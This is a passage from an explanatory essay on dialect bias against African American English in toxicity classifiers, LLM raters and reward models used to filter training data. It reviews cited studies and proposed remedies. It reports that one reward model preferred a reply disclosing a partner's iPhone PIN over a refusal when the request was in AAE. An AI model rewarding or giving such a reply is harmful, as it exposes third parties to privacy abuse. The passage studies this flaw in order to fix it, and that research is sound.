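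SafeBeam could turn a small difference in scores into a firm preference for standard English. If the taggers had flagged 20% of AAE text and 5% of other text, a model that predicted the tag from dialect alone would give it a probability of 0.01 after AAE and 0.0025 after standard English. Both values indicate that the text is probably harmless, but at each token SafeBeam ranks the candidates and drops the half with the highest tag probabilities. If two harmless candidates were in AAE and two were in standard English, it would drop both AAE candidates.

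An AAE prompt would raise the tag's probability for all candidates, so it would not affect the ranking. If every candidate were in AAE, half would survive, but probably those with the fewest features that the taggers tended to flag. A fixed limit would treat dialect better than a ranking. A program that dropped only candidates that were more likely harmful than not would keep all four in this example.

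### Newer classifiers and language models as raters

Labels made today may not have the biases that researchers measured in 2019. Once Perspective closes, developers will have to use Detoxify, another classifier or a general language model. Evidence since 2024 suggests that dialect bias persists in many of these tools, though its direction varies.

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested Unitary's toxic-bert classifier. On average, its toxicity scores were 1.8 times as high for AAE text as for standard English, and its "identity hate" scores were 8.8 times as high. These ratios do not show how many harmless texts cross a threshold, and the second could be large even if both averages were tiny. Korbak and colleagues used a different Unitary model, the "unbiased" one, so Ghimire's figures may not apply to their labels.

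Some newer filters make the opposite mistake and miss harmful text in dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) examined the safety filters of image generators, using 4,616 prompts in standard English and translations of each into five other varieties, including AAE, Chicano English and Singaporean English. One filter flagged too many harmless dialect prompts, while OpenAI's Moderation API missed harmful ones. If a developer used a classifier with the second fault to label training text, it would label abusive AAE as "good". AAE would remain common in the good text, but a model trained with those labels could then answer AAE prompts with more abuse. A high share of AAE in the good text therefore doesn't show that a classifier treats the dialect fairly.

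Language models used as raters show smaller gaps between dialects, but they are not very accurate. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, had three small models rate statements from ToxiGen in 60 varieties of ten language groups, including Arabic, Bengali, Finnish and Kurdish. They made most of the versions with machine translation or rule-based programs. Their measure of dialect consistency is

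$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{standard}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{i}\,\big|$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_i$ is the model's accuracy on dialect $i$ and $m$ is the number of dialects. The three models scored 98.5%, 98.4% and 91.8%. The least consistent one did worst on Latvian (86.0%) and Finnish (87.5%). On English dialects, all three scored between 96% and 98%.

Those scores are less reassuring than they look, because the models agreed with human ratings only about 49% of the time. A model that gave every statement the same rating would be perfectly consistent but useless. The measure also compares only how often a model is wrong, not which kind of error it makes. A rater that called harmless AAE toxic and missed abuse in standard English equally often would score 100%, although its labels would exclude harmless AAE from the text marked non-toxic. Faisal and colleagues'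 results also show that the standard variety isn't always the easiest to rate. In Arabic, two of the three models were most accurate on the North Mesopotamian variety.

Reward models are another possible source of labels, since Quark's method can use any reward. Developers train these models on human choices between replies, then use them to train chatbots to give the replies people prefer. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. When rule-based programs had translated the text into AAE, the models' accuracy at picking the better reply fell by an average of four percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One model correctly scored a refusal higher when a user requested a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but scored the reply that gave the PIN higher when the request was in AAE.

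All 17 models also scored standard English replies above AAE ones, even when the prompt was in AAE. Awkward translations may explain part of this, since AAE speakers rated one of the translation programs only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. When people had written both versions, nine models scored the AAE version higher, six scored the standard English version higher, and two showed no clear difference. Those pairs were mostly tweets without prompts, so they are a poor match for chatbot replies. The evidence that reward models are less accurate in AAE also depends on translated text, but it at least compares two replies in the same dialect.

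Developers usually apply reward models after pretraining, so a reward model that scores standard English above minority dialects could undo part of whatever dialect ability the labels had preserved.

### Remedies

A better classifier needs better ratings, and people who speak the dialect are the obvious source. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* traces part of the bias to the ratings rather than the tweets, since raters were more lenient once they were told the dialect, which native speakers would already recognize. But native speakers do not all agree on what is acceptable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, Deas and colleagues' three annotators reached 0.75 on whether a text had AAE features, but only 0.19 on whether a language model should generate it and −0.02 on whether it reinforced stereotypes. Averaging such ratings into one score would hide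 this disagreement. Speakers could still reliably correct the simplest error, mistaking AAE grammar for abuse.

A developer could also set a higher threshold for AAE, so that the classifier flags the same share of harmless text in AAE as in other text. In the illustrative example, raising the threshold by 0.8 standard deviations would reduce the share of AAE flagged from 20% to 5%, and AAE would then make up 2% of both the good and the bad text. This correction is fair if the classifier adds the same amount to every AAE score. In that case, if it catches 90% of insults in other text, it would catch 98% of insults in AAE at the common threshold and 90% at the higher one.

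Raising the threshold for AAE backfires if the classifier also fails to recognise abuse in AAE, as the Moderation API did in some tests. A classifier that caught 70% of AAE insults at the common threshold would catch about 39% at the higher one. A developer therefore needs ratings of both harmless and abusive AAE before changing the threshold.

Separate thresholds also require a reliable way to identify the dialect, and evidence from C4 suggests there isn't one. Texts about rappers or lists of their names would be mistaken for AAE and get the lenient threshold, while AAE that the dialect model missed would not. The texts mistaken for AAE would hardly raise overall toxicity, because there are so few of them. But they would make up much of the "good" text that resembles AAE, so the language model could learn a caricature of the dialect from them.

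Separate labels for dialect and toxicity would deal more directly with the model's writing. Each text would carry two labels, such as "AAE" and "good", and a model that had learned them perfectly would follow

$$p(x \mid \text{AAE}, \text{good}) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{AAE})\; p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{good} \mid \text{AAE})}$$

The share of AAE in the training data doesn't appear in this formula. Given both labels, the model would write non-toxic AAE no matter how rare the dialect was under "good". But it needs enough examples with both labels to learn the combination. In the illustrative example, 160 sentences would carry both labels at the loose threshold and only one or two at the strict one. The classifier would also still remove the AAE words and constructions that it most often mistakes for abuse. Dialect labels would therefore work best with a corrected threshold.

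Dialect labels require someone to decide when to apply the label for African American English (AAE). A program that guesses from a person's writing makes an inference closely tied to race, and it may reply in a dialect that the person did not want from a machine. Letting users choose the dialect would avoid the guess. Mire and colleagues warn that systems with a better grasp of AAE could also increase surveillance of its speakers.

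Researchers can also change the dialect of a trained model's replies without labels. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* shifted a model's internal activity towards AAE while it wrote. This improved the match with the prompt's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative tested and left standard English largely fluent. The method does not correct the toxicity classifier, so a separate output filter could still block the reply.

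The scarcity of AAE in the training data limits all of these remedies, because none of them adds more. Transcripts of conversations would be a better source than song lyrics or advertising, and 11 of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to keep transcripts than lyrics or tweets. But few transcripts are online, and collecting more would mean working with speakers and getting their consent. Deas and colleagues warn that taking speakers' text without consent could expose private information and spread misleading versions of the dialect.
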